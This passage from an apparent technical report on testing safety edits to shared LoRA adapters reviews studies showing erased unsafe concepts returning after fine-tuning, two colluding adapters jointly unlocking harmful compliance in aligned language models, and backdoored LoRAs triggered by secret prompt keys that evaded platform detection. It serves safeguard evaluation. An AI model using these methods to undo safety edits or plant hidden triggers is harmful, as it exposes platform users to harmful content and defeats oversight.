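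Published guidance on safeguards deals mainly with language models that companies run on their own servers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends a process with five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, preferably with the attackers and assumptions in mind.
2. List the planned safeguards.
3. Gather evidence that they work, such as red-teaming, tests on existing datasets and automated attacks. Third parties should collect or assess some of it.
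4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

The proposed protocol closely matches the first and third steps. It is stricter in requiring a weak edit as a control and a particular sample size, neither of which the Institute's summary requires. It also follows the Institute's advice on third parties, because someone other than the developer must hold back the attacks that the developer shouldn't see before testing.

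An edited LoRA differs most from a hosted model when it comes to reassessment. If someone finds a new jailbreak for a hosted model, the company can change the safeguards for everyone that day. A platform that distributes an edited LoRA can improve its editing procedure and replace the file, but it can't recall copies already downloaded. Testing before release therefore matters more for an edited LoRA, and the test budget should allow for attackers who keep the file for years.

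### What no prompt test covers

Every tier above tests the edited weights unchanged. An edit could pass them all and still fail once someone changes the weights, because blocking a concept for a set of prompts doesn't remove the model's ability to draw it. *Erased or Dormant?* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) makes this argument about UCE and ESD, and reports that erased concepts often returned after a small amount of further training.

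**Ordinary fine-tuning.** Edits to image models rarely survive later fine-tuning intact, even when the new training has nothing to do with the edit. This is the main finding of He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*. They used UCE to remove unsafe content from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then trained the model on 1,220 harmless pictures in the style of the manga series *Naruto*. People rated one picture for each of 50 prompts:

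| Model | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided | Blacked out by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 28 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Edited | 36 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Edited, then trained with a LoRA | 31 | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| Edited, then trained with DoRA | 42 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Edited, then fully retrained | 39 | 8 | 3 | 0 |

The number of unsafe pictures rose after LoRA training, after training with DoRA (a variant of LoRA) and after full retraining. After LoRA training, it was back to about the level of the unedited model. But Stable Diffusion's safety filter had blacked out seven of the edited model's pictures, so the raters couldn't judge them. If all seven were unsafe, the edited model's total would be 9, compared with 15 after LoRA training, 5 after DoRA and 8 after full retraining. Only the result for LoRA training clearly shows a weaker block.

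For that result, He and colleagues applied the LoRA only to the text encoder, so the edited cross-attention weights did not change. Training probably shifted the text embeddings so that the edit no longer redirected unsafe prompts as it had before. On FLUX, a newer image model, the edit reduced the number of unsafe pictures from 11 to 3 out of 50, and fine-tuning raised it to 7.

How the developer stores the edit also seems to matter. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested ESD edits made by changing the whole model or by adding a separate safety LoRA, then trained the edited models on harmless pictures of Pokémon. Training a new LoRA on top of the safety LoRA raised the share of unsafe pictures from 3.9 to 20.0 percent. When the edit had changed the whole model, training a LoRA left the share almost unchanged, going from 9.2 to 8.9 percent, though pictures with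 nudity rose slightly, from 1.8 to 2.3 percent.

Kim and colleagues recommend removing the safety LoRA during training and restoring it afterwards. That wouldn't work with *LoRAShield*, because the edit and the owner's face are in the same file. A platform should therefore treat a retrained LoRA as a new upload and edit and test it again, even if whoever retrained it meant no harm.

Tae and colleagues tested relearning by retraining edited models to bring back erased concepts. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, explicit nudity rose from 8.6 to 40.3 percent of pictures, averaged over six edits. On FLUX.1-dev, it rose from 7.6 to 50.5 percent. Retraining restored more erased content than any prompt attack they tried, for all six edits on both models.

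Resistance to relearning also depends on the base model. MACE held up best on Stable Diffusion, where nudity returned in 20.0 percent of pictures, but worst on FLUX.1-dev, where it returned in 58.3 percent. None of these edits was to a shared LoRA, but they show that a good score on prompt tests poorly predicts what someone can get from a model by retraining it.

A LoRA that passes every test by itself can still misbehave when loaded with another. *Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026) demonstrates this in three aligned language models, using one adapter for maths and one for writing style. The models complied with none of the openly harmful requests in one test set when either adapter was loaded alone, but with 80 to 100 percent of them when both were loaded, depending on the model and the judge.

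Ding designed the two adapters to work together, and pairing either of them with an unrelated adapter had no comparable effect. Accidental combinations are therefore a smaller worry than deliberate ones. But a platform can't test every combination, because a library of 10,000 LoRAs contains almost 50 million pairs. At 20 minutes per pair, testing them all on one graphics card would take about 1,900 years. A tester can include a few popular adapters, especially ones related to the target concept, and should claim robustness only for the combinations tested.

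The threat model in *LoRAShield* assumes an honest owner, but the person who uploads a LoRA may have built harmful behaviour into it. In *Customization under Fire*, Chen and colleagues made image LoRAs that produced harmful pictures only when the prompt contained a secret key. They report success rates close to 100 percent on two sharing platforms, which did not detect the files. The hidden behaviour also survived when users merged the LoRA with others more than five times.

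A prompt test will almost certainly miss such a trigger. If the trigger were a random pair of tokens from CLIP's vocabulary of about 49,000, there would be 2.4 billion possibilities, but the worked design makes only 2,380 pictures with each LoRA. An optimised search might find another input with the same effect, but nobody appears to have tested this on an edited LoRA. Platforms that accept files from strangers would also need to examine the weights, though Chen and colleagues report that even advanced detection methods struggled to identify the poisoned files.
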